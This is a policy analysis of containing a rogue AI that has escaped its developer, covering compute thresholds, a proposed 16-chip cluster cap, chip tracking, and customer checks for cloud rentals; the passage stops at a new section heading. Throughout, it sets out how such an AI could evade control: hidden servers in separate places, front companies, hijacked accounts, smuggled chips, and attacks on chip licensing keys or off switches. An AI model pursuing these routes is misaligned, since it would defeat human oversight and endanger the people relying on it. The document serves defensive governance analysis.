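Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, expects that soon "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", Futurism reports. Some AI safety researchers think this could be true even of an AI only about as capable as a person. The world has many chips that nobody tracks, and a server or two can sit in an ordinary office building. Copies in separate places could keep their money and hardware apart, so finding one group wouldn't lead investigators to the rest. Governments have struggled for decades to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks, even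 with huge resources. A few countries with lax rules might be enough to keep the AI running.

Other researchers think that a rogue AI would be noticed as it grew. More copies need more chips and more money, and each payment or break-in is another chance for someone to notice. Governments could make it much harder to spend the proceeds of crime on chips, even if the crime itself may be hard to prevent. METR's findings partly support this view, because the agents it studied made obvious mistakes when they tried to hide. But METR studied machines that one company controls, and nobody has that kind of control over rented and hijacked computers spread across many countries.

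Both sides can agree that the AI would probably stay small. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had about 350 times as much compute as a rogue AI with 5,000 H100e. If research speed grows with the square root of compute (λ = 0.5), OpenAI would improve its AI about 19 times as fast as the rogue AI would improve itself. Better tracking of new chips could widen the gap as old ones wear out. On this argument, legitimate users will always have far more chips, so a few surviving copies would be a crime problem rather than a threat to humanity.

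Whether legitimate users always keep their advantage in computing power over a rogue AI depends on what they do with their chips. Most of those chips serve paying customers, and defenders have to obey laws that a rogue AI can ignore. The advantage would also help much less if the companies' own AIs were misaligned and sided with the escaped one. Governments might halt AI development because it had become too dangerous, and a rogue AI could then keep improving while legitimate developers did not.

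A world that could agree on a halt could probably also cut off most of a rogue AI's chips. But restraining a few large companies with easy-to-find data centers is easier than finding every hidden server. Once the weights of a roughly human-level AI are loose, it looks realistic to keep the AI below 0.1% of the world's compute, but not to eliminate it.

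## Limits on training, limits on running models, and caps on cluster size

Keeping a rogue AI that small would require rules about the chips it runs on, but most existing AI rules concern the amount of compute a developer uses to train a model.

Regulators count training compute because a developer can estimate the FLOP before a run starts and an inspector can check the figure afterwards, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that a high threshold exempts small companies, universities and individual researchers. Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, since better data and methods can produce a more capable model with the same FLOP. The 166 experts who answered the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about what role training compute should play.

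The table lists the main thresholds. The European figures come from the European Commission and the law firm Slaughter and May, and the American ones from KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

| Law | Threshold (training FLOP) | Applies from | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 | August 2025 | Document the model, comply with copyright law |
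| EU AI Act, models presumed to pose systemic risk | 10^25 | August 2025 | Assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control |
| California | 10^26 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents |
| New York | 10^26 | January 2027 | As in California |
| Illinois | 10^26 | January 2027 | As in California, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 |

The EU's July 2026 amendments delayed duties for many high-risk systems (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026) but seem to have left the 10^25 compute threshold unchanged. Euronews (2025) quoted a technology lobby group's complaint that the proposal did not raise an "outdated compute threshold".

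None of these laws sets a maximum. A company can train a model of any size if it meets the duties in the last column. In the three states, only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have to write a safety framework. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models are above 10^26 FLOP so far, with about 30 expected by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Congress might go further. In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override the state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

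### Why training limits don't reach an existing model

A training threshold applies while a developer is making the weights. Once the weights exist, running them takes very little compute compared with training. A rogue AI running 30 Mistral Large 4 agents on one eight-chip server would use about 4×10^21 FLOP in a year. Even if the state laws counted running as well as training, the server would take more than 20,000 years to reach their threshold.

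According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), California and New York count fine-tuning and other material modifications toward a model's total training compute. In the EU, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A rogue AI that fine-tuned itself on a few servers would stay far below that threshold. New York's original law also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the legislature dropped that clause in 2026. The clause had closed a gap, because distillation makes models that fit on small hardware more capable.

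The rogue AI's developer would be responsible for reporting the incident. California, New York and Illinois all count it as a critical incident if a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls. California allows 15 days to report one, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three require notice within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. If an escaped AI doubled its copies every three days, there would be 32 times as many by California's 15-day deadline.

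So a training limit can prevent the next system but has no hold on the present one.

### Controls on running a model

The most direct control would be a limit on how much inference compute any one customer or model could use. It would restrict how many copies of itself a rogue AI could run, though it wouldn't stop the first. It would also restrict ordinary customers, who pay to run models. A limit of 1,000 H100e per model would still let a rogue AI run thousands of agents, but it would be too low for any popular chatbot. Regulators would have to exempt the big services, and enforcement would then depend on knowing who is running what on every chip. None of the laws above contains such a limit.

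Data centers could also run only approved models, much as some phones accept only approved apps. Software would compute a fingerprint of each weights file, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, and load the file only if the code was on a list. This would keep a rogue AI's weights off every chip that enforced the list, but it wouldn't stop an escaped copy of an approved model, such as Mistral Large 4, because the escaped copy would have the same fingerprint as every other copy.

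An approved list would heavily burden people who modify models. Each fine-tuned version has a new fingerprint, so companies and researchers would need permission for routine work. No government seems to require such a list for AI chips, and enforcing it against a chip's owner would take new hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives its lowest readiness grade to hardware that controls how people use a chip, meaning it has no working prototype.

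They give a medium grade to chips that can run models but can't train them efficiently. An AI with only these chips could not train a successor, but it could still run as many copies of itself as before and do the part of fine-tuning that requires only inference. Universities and companies that train their own models would need other machines. Manufacturers already sell chips designed mainly for inference, but making training impractical on them is a different engineering problem.

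With a cap on cluster size, regulators don't have to judge which models are safe. People can do what they like with a few chips, and anyone with more has to accept monitoring. This burdens laboratories and businesses that have their own server rooms. No country has such a cap, but a detailed proposal for one exists.

### The MIRI agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superhuman AI until people can do it safely. They belong to the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher also proposed the "Off Switch". The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The main limits are:

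- Every cluster above 16 H100e has to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor.
- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- People may keep using models that already exist, but may not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
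- Smaller runs need no approval.

The cluster cap helps enforce the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed take about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore easily do a training run large enough to require reporting, but would need an impractically long time to break the ban.

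The 10^24 FLOP threshold for the training ban is a cautious guess. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous system. MIRI therefore set the threshold below the compute used for the leading models of 2025, which it didn't consider dangerous in the relevant sense. DeepSeek used about four times the threshold to train R1, and xAI used 500 times the threshold for Grok 4. MIRI also expected a year or two to pass before any treaty took effect, during which better methods would make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable.

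Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 chips partly to avoid affecting ordinary people. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The team also considered which clusters inspectors could find. They think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are uncertain about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult. They concede that inspectors probably couldn't monitor 16-chip clusters reliably.

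In 2026 the team added a limit on total memory, equal to that of 16 H100s. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the limit is meant to make it harder to train a large model secretly across many small clusters. A single standard server with eight of the newer B200s counts as about 20 H100e, which is over the cap, and also exceeds the memory limit, so its owner would have to put it under monitoring.

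Countries would have 120 days to find the larger clusters and gather them into declared facilities. Big data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The technical body would have to approve any later transfer, and it would count broken chips as working until inspectors had certified that they were destroyed.

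Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, power readings and the owners' declarations, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether it matched. Owners would have to switch off chips that inspectors couldn't check. Scher and colleagues think the chips have to be gathered together for now, because today's chips aren't secure enough for remote monitoring. They estimate that more secure versions would take two to five years to develop.

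These checks are mainly meant to tell training from inference. One option is to slow the links between chips, since training by the methods of 2025 needs much faster links than inference does. This could be expensive for ordinary users, who would get far fewer tokens from each chip.

Scher and colleagues accept that falling compute needs would undermine all of these limits. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold a year, and conclude that the cluster size at which inspections begin would have to fall just as fast. A cap of 16 H100e would then drop below a single H100 in under three years and to the level of one top gaming card in about four. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

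The treaty would restrict research that makes training much cheaper, spreads it across unmonitored sites or improves AI chips. The head of the technical body could also tighten the thresholds immediately for 30 days, but the United States and China would have to agree to keep them tighter after that. A rogue AI would ignore the research restrictions, but it would lose much of the published work that it could otherwise copy.

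### Other plans for a halt

The treaty mostly limits training, and its drafters say that governments need to adopt it before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments would also have to control inference, which is more invasive and much harder to verify. In August 2025 the drafters thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could advance AI research very much. That view is harder to maintain now that AI completes about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision.

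*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also covers this later situation. Barnett and colleagues distinguish three powers that governments might need: to restrict training, inference, and post-training (further training of a finished model). They list tools for each power and grade how ready each tool is. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers, and restricting work at the level of a whole data center get the top grade, which means no technical obstacle remains. Gathering chips into declared facilities gets a medium grade, and controls on home computers get the lowest.

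Barnett and colleagues also sketch two plans of their own. In "Last-minute Wake-up", governments act only after AI has done substantial harm. They first respond to the emergency and then set up worldwide monitoring, which may have to include inference. Home computers would be exempt unless sufficiently advanced models had already spread or dangerous AI needed very little compute. That exemption might not last, because the weights of Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3 are already public. The "Chip Production Moratorium" would pause the manufacture of new AI chips, and rival countries could easily check each other's compliance. It would do little against a rogue AI that needs only a tiny fraction of the chips that already exist.

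The advocacy group PauseAI uses "pause button" for the related idea that governments should build the means to halt the training of the most powerful models before they need to use it. Like the treaty, the button is aimed at large training runs, so it would not shut down a copy of an AI already running on a rented server.

### Two rogue AIs under the cap

The table shows what a rogue AI could do with one unmonitored cluster of H100s if every country enforced the 16-chip cap, including the memory limit. The training figures are for chips running at half their maximum speed.

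| Task | Hardware needed | Possible under the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Run Mistral Large 4 with 30 agents | 8 H100s | Yes, with room for a second copy |
| Run Kimi K3 | 20 H100s | No |
| Run a model with 5 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 40 H100s | No |
| Fine-tune all of Mistral Large 4 | 210 H100s | No |
| Train a model with 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s for 2 years | Barely |
| Repeat the training of Grok 4 | 16 H100s for 1,000 years | No |

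The cap would do little to stop an AI that needs only one server per copy. Each cluster could hold two servers, which together could run 60 agents. At Epoch AI's central ratio, those agents would do the work of about 240 people. Growing would be harder, because to use 5,000 H100e the AI would need more than 300 sites, each with its own electricity supply and people who might reveal the operation. This arrangement would be illegal, because the treaty counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, but inspectors would have to find the sites before anyone could enforce the cap.

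The AI could also rent servers in a monitored data center. Inspectors looking for illegal training might well overlook it there, because the treaty permits inference.

The memory limit would be a bigger obstacle to the largest models. If the strongest closed models have more than 5 trillion parameters, a stolen copy would not fit in an unmonitored cluster. The AI would have to compress itself or spread each copy over several sites.

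The cap would constrain an AI far more if it needed a large training run to improve. Even if training methods improved threefold a year, it would take more than six years before a one-year run on 16 H100s could match Grok 4. But if improvements that need little compute turn out to be enough, the cap wouldn't hold the AI back for long.

All this assumes that the cap works. With 1,000 hidden H100s, a 10^24 FLOP run would take 12 days instead of two years.

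### Objections

Sixteen chips is a very low limit for ordinary computing. Many university laboratories and small companies would come under international inspection for owning a server or two. Scher and colleagues reply that owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work, and that the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. But a cap of 64 H100e would affect fewer people, and repeating Grok 4's training under it would still take about 250 years. The case for 16 depends on the fear that a training run much smaller than Grok 4's could soon be dangerous. That fear is reasonable because methods are improving quickly, but nobody knows whether the right cap is 16, 64 or 500.

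Concentration of power is a more serious worry. The treaty would give governments a register of who owns large amounts of computing power and a reason to keep track of AI researchers. The United States and China could each veto other countries' larger training runs. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. They also argue that not halting would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence. That argument is much weaker for anyone who expects AI progress to be slow, or control of AI to remain spread among many companies.

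Efficiency gains are the hardest objection to answer, because the research ban might have to hold for decades and a single invention could undo years of enforcement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training about sevenfold, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate a far larger reduction at large scale. Such a jump could come with little warning. A rogue AI that made one would have good reason to keep it secret, and inspectors would go on enforcing a cap that no longer worked.

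## Tracking chips and verifying where they are

Inspectors can't enforce a cap on hidden clusters unless they know where the chips are, and nobody has a complete list. A chip may change hands several times between the factory and the data center, and each seller may know little about where it goes after the next sale.

### From the factory to the data center

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chips reach their users. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy finished servers from companies such as Super Micro and Dell, or go through a few big distributors, which usually sell to small resellers around the world. The table shows who would normally know a chip's location at each stage.

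| Stage | Who knows where the chip is |
|---|---|
| Manufacture | TSMC and the company that ordered the chip |
| Server assembly | The server builder, and usually Nvidia |
| Export | The exporter, and the US government if it required a license or a shipping record |
| Resale | The reseller and its customer |
| Operation | The data center's operator, and Nvidia if the operator runs its tracking software |

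Chips can reach the wrong buyer even when the manufacturer first sells them. The Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS. A list that started with Nvidia's sales would have missed all of them.

Resale is probably the weakest stage. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a reseller's smuggling only if they knew about it, though US rules require them to look into warning signs. A foreign reseller is liable too, but American investigators may need another government's help to see its records or arrest anyone.

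A chip registry would combine these records, listing each chip's serial number, owner and location. Owners would have to report every sale or move. Avellar and Grunewald want the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, to run the registry. They concede that the registry might not cover resales in countries that refuse to cooperate.

### Inspections

An inspector can visit a data center and compare the serial numbers on its chips with the registry. This is effective but expensive, and smugglers can prepare for it. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The group allegedly replaced the missing servers with replicas that didn't work but had the right labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during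 an inspection. So inspectors should also switch the machines on and verify the chips' identities electronically.

BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate for inspection. If a company had secretly sold 5 percent of its chips, a request for 60 random chips would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the missing ones. If it had sold only 1 percent, BIS would need to request about 300 for the same chance. Data centers already replace faulty chips, so removing a few more shouldn't disrupt them much.

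### Measuring distance by signal delay

Location verification lets an authority check a chip remotely:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied.
3. The landmark measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. They have to go there and back, so:

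*maximum distance in km = 100 × reply time in milliseconds*

A reply within one millisecond means the chip is within 100 km of the landmark. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables don't run straight, network equipment adds delays, and the chip takes time to sign its reply.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away, so a chip there would need about 20 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and everywhere farther away. Using several landmarks can narrow the area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests also using network data for chips near a border, where the authorities need more precision.

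Delays can only make a chip seem farther away. An owner can slow down the replies of a chip in Singapore until it seems it could be in China, but can't make a chip in China reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds. A slow reply alone doesn't prove that a chip has been moved, because the network may just be busy. If a chip never replies quickly, the authorities should send an inspector.

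Radio signals travel about 300,000 km a second, so if a chip's owner could use a radio link, the strict limit on the chip's distance is 150 km per millisecond of round-trip delay. Some systems also estimate a chip's likely distance from typical network delays, which are much longer than the physical minimum. A smuggler with an unusually fast private line could make such a system underestimate the chip's distance.

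A smuggler with a chip in China couldn't fake a reply from Singapore by forwarding the random number to the chip, because that would take too long. The smuggler would have to hack the landmark, or extract the chip's secret key and use it to sign the reply on a computer near the landmark. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose recognizing chips by traits of the hardware instead, and their method identified up to 100 percent of chips correctly in small tests.

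The system would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to write the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Researchers have already demonstrated a basic version on H100s. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses doubt that H100s are secure enough against owners who reinstall older software, so a reliable version might need new chips. The method also can't find a chip that is switched off in a warehouse or in transit.

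Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five types of method for verifying where chips are, including inspections by mail and by video. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise said that only physical inspections and signal-delay checks were accurate, secure, repeatable and possible to verify (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in none of them did inspections find more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks. It still recommends inspections for following up suspicious results.

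Signal-delay checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is usually precise enough to identify the country but not to tell nearby data centers apart, so the authorities would still need a registry to know which building to visit.

### What Nvidia and Congress are doing

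Nvidia introduced a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. The tool estimates a chip's location from signal delays and data reported by the server, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Nvidia gave no start date and didn't say what would happen to companies that refuse.

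Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. If those were all B200s, they would equal about 250,000 H100e, or half a percent of the world's stock. The signed replies that prove a chip's identity work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of verification for advanced chips exported from the United States or transferred abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to start requiring a security mechanism, up from 180 days in the original bill. The department could choose signal-delay checks, but periodic inspections would also be enough. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the law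 passed, and a registry would be optional.

Rehman argues that inspections should be random, because owners who know the date can prepare. A bigger problem for stopping a rogue AI is that the bill doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, where most AI compute ends up.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026).

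The bill is not yet law, but it is one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers may add to the annual defense bill, whose final text was expected in December 2026. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chair Tim Scott signaled support for tighter chip measures that committee members want in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require a license to operate advanced chips.

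### Controls that go beyond location

Verifying a chip's location doesn't stop it from working. Researchers have also proposed chips that enforce limits themselves.

A chip with an expiring license would perform a set amount of computation, then stop unless its owner obtained a new license signed by whoever controls the system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip, each of which checks the license separately. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all 10,000 would use at most 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. An alternative design uses a single security processor in a tamper-proof case, which is easier to protect physically but leaves an attacker only one device to defeat.

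Other chips could be designed to limit how many of them can work together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests selling such chips to countries that wouldn't be allowed to buy normal ones. It also discusses remote disabling, which would let an authority switch off chips that smugglers had diverted.

| Control | Effect on a rogue AI with its own hidden chips | Effect on a rogue AI renting chips | What an attacker could do with it |
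|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licenses | Chips stop when the license runs out | Little, because the owner keeps renewing | Block renewals for others, or issue its own licenses |
| Limits on linking chips | Large models and training become slow or impossible | The same, if the rented chips have limits | Remove the limit from its own chips |
| Remote disabling | Chips stop if the signal can reach them | Chips stop once someone identifies them | Shut down other people's data centers |

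Expiring licenses would be the most useful of these measures against hidden chips, because they would stop a chip without anyone having to find it. A limit of eight linked chips would be less useful, since a rogue AI could still run 30 Mistral Large 4 agents on each server.

None of these mechanisms is close to ready. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and puts those that enforce limits inside the chip among the least mature. Expiring licenses need chips that measure their own computation. Ansari cites an estimate that these chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough data centers. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and an attacker could probably tamper with them.

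A rogue AI that is good at hacking would also have reason to attack these controls. If it stole the key that signs licenses, it could keep its own chips running while stopping the chips of the people trying to catch it. A flaw in a remote off switch could let it shut down many data centers at once. No AI has done this, but the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good reason to take the risk seriously.

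The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law opposes the Chip Security Act partly because it fears new flaws like the one found in the Clipper chip. The US government promoted that chip in the 1990s to encrypt phone calls while giving the authorities a way to listen in. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it, according to the Center's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. However, the bill's supporters at the CAIS Action Fund, in *The Chip Security Act*, quote a clause stating that the bill doesn't require a kill switch.

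It would help if several organizations each held part of the signing key and data-center staff loaded licenses by hand instead of over the internet. Choosing how long licenses should last is harder. If they lasted a month, defenders would have up to a month to repair a hacked licensing system before their own chips stopped, but a rogue AI could also run for up to a month on chips it had stolen. Location checks are safer in that an attacker who hacked a landmark could falsify locations but couldn't stop any chips.

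### How many chips smugglers have diverted

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each was about as powerful as an H100, together they equal about 2 percent of all AI compute sold by the end of 2025, and 90 times the 5,000 H100e that a successful rogue AI might rent.

The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to guess how many smuggling schemes nobody has found. Prosecutions and journalists have revealed over ten, which sets a minimum. Feldgoise points out that it matters a lot whether 50 or 90 percent of smuggling is hidden. At 50 percent, the true total is twice what investigators have found, and at 90 percent it is ten times as much.

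On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a supply chain with many layers, according to *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China* (Cirrone, 2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

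Senators also asked why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, in June 2025. Huang said that during inspections, Megaspeed seemed not to want Nvidia to look at some of the boxes. He still testified that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. The case illustrates how little a seller may know even after visiting a customer, though Nvidia also has a financial reason not to investigate too closely.

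Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US officials hid tracking devices in shipments they thought smugglers might divert. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a small budget and outdated technology, so it can't follow every shipment.

A rogue AI would probably find smuggling harder than these groups did, because any of its human helpers might report it. But it could do a lot with far fewer chips. It also might not have to smuggle anything itself, because a company that already has smuggled chips may rent them out without asking many questions.

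### Finding a rogue AI on a tracked chip

Suppose investigators trace a cyberattack to a rogue AI on a server. A good registry would let them look up the owner and the building and, if the owner cooperated, have the machine switched off within hours. Without one, they might spend days working through resellers and shell companies while the AI copied itself elsewhere.

Location checks would not reveal which servers a rogue AI is using, because a chip it has rented or hijacked is still in the right building with the right owner. Companies already exploit this gap. Scott said at the December hearing that Chinese developers had reportedly made remote use of advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). To catch a rogue AI doing the same, cloud companies would have to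 check who their customers are or detect what the chips are running.

Older chips would also be a problem for years. If the world's stock of compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips in use today will make up about 15 percent of it in two years, but that will still be tens of millions of H100 equivalents, far more than a rogue AI would need. Fleet Intelligence also doesn't cover gaming cards, each of which can run a small model.

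Tracking would work best against a rogue AI that tried to stockpile new chips in secret, by buying them through front companies or getting them from a sponsor who had promised to keep them elsewhere. If tracking blocked these routes, the AI would have to use older hardware or run on other people's machines, where the owners could switch it off if they noticed it.

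## Identity checks for customers of cloud computing

A rogue AI that rents chips has to become a cloud company's customer. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would require cloud companies to verify customers' identities before renting them large amounts of compute. Banks have worked under such rules for decades, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed adapting them for AI chips. At the time, American cloud companies had no duty to verify their customers' identities, and they still seem to have none for most customers.

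### What a provider would have to do

The scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The government sets a threshold, an amount of compute above which the checks apply. Cloud companies already count chip-hours for billing, so they can tell when a customer is getting close.
2. The provider identifies the customer. A company would show proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and a list of directors.
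3. The provider identifies the beneficial owners, the people who really control the company. The US Treasury's definition covers anyone who has substantial control or at least a quarter of the ownership.
4. The provider checks these details against government registries and finds out what the compute is for.
5. The provider watches for changes, such as a jump in usage, and reports high-risk customers to the government. One warning sign is money from an unclear source.
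6. The provider refuses or cuts off customers who break the rules, and keeps records of whom it accepted and whom it turned away.

A cloud company can cut off a customer's access to chips at any time by ending the rental, but an exporter can't recall chips it has sold.

### The rules so far

In January 2024 BIS, the US export-control agency, proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. They would also have had to report foreign customers whose training runs could produce a large model useful for cyberattacks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024).

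The public comment period for the proposed rule closed in April 2024, and no final rule seems to have followed. The proposal rested on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked one of them, President Biden's order on AI, in January 2025. The rule would have covered only foreign customers anyway, so a rogue AI that passed for an American business would have avoided most of the checks.

Since then the government has focused on Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. This used to be legal. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, Gear Live reports.

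BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any overseas data center that will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Those already serving such companies have 90 days to get a license. Recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies are exempt.

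Exporters also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud deals delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

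Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At Epoch AI's central ratio of workers to H100s, that is enough to run about 11,000 human-equivalent workers.

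A rogue AI could rent more than that without breaking the rule, because the rule depends on where the customer's parent company is based. But a data center operator in Malaysia now has a strong reason to find out who its large customers are, and some of those checks could also expose other kinds of front company.

The EU seems to have no equivalent of the American rules. It requires companies that register domain names to verify their customers, but not companies that rent out chips. China has required real-name registration for many online services since its Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017. Its big cloud companies verify customers before renting them even one server, which is a stricter check on small rentals than the American rules impose.

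### When the customer is an AI

An AI has no passport or date of birth and can't legally own a company, so an honest application would fail at the second step. In a footnote, Egan and Heim suggest checking that customers are legitimate legal entities, so that an AI trying to copy itself can't sign up. A rogue AI would probably use somebody else's identity instead.

If a rogue AI hijacked an existing account, the owner would already have passed the checks. Only the monitoring in step five could help, for example by flagging a sudden tripling of usage. Banking rules are moving toward fewer repeat checks. In November 2026 the US Treasury proposed permanently ending the duty to verify a company's owners every time the company opens another account (Newsroom America, *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements*, 2026). This would save honest companies a lot of paperwork,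 but a cloud rule that copied it would make old, verified accounts more valuable to a thief.

A front company is harder to detect, because its registration and its directors' documents may be genuine. The Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner covers only individuals, so an AI-controlled company would name the person fronting for the AI. An investigator might notice that the company had no products and no obvious source of income. Egan and Heim suggest that the government could make spot checks, which is realistic for the few very large customers they had in mind but would be much harder for everyone who rents a server.

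People could also rent computing power on the AI's behalf, perhaps without knowing who they were working for. The provider would correctly verify their identities, and the rental would still go ahead. The check would give investigators someone to question later, and it might deter some people from helping, since they would have to give their own names.

Resellers make it harder to identify who is using the computing power. Gear Live asks how a data center operator in Thailand is supposed to know who is behind a customer that is officially a Singaporean intermediary. Unless the reseller runs the same checks on its own customers, the operator knows only the reseller's identity.

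### Rentals below the threshold

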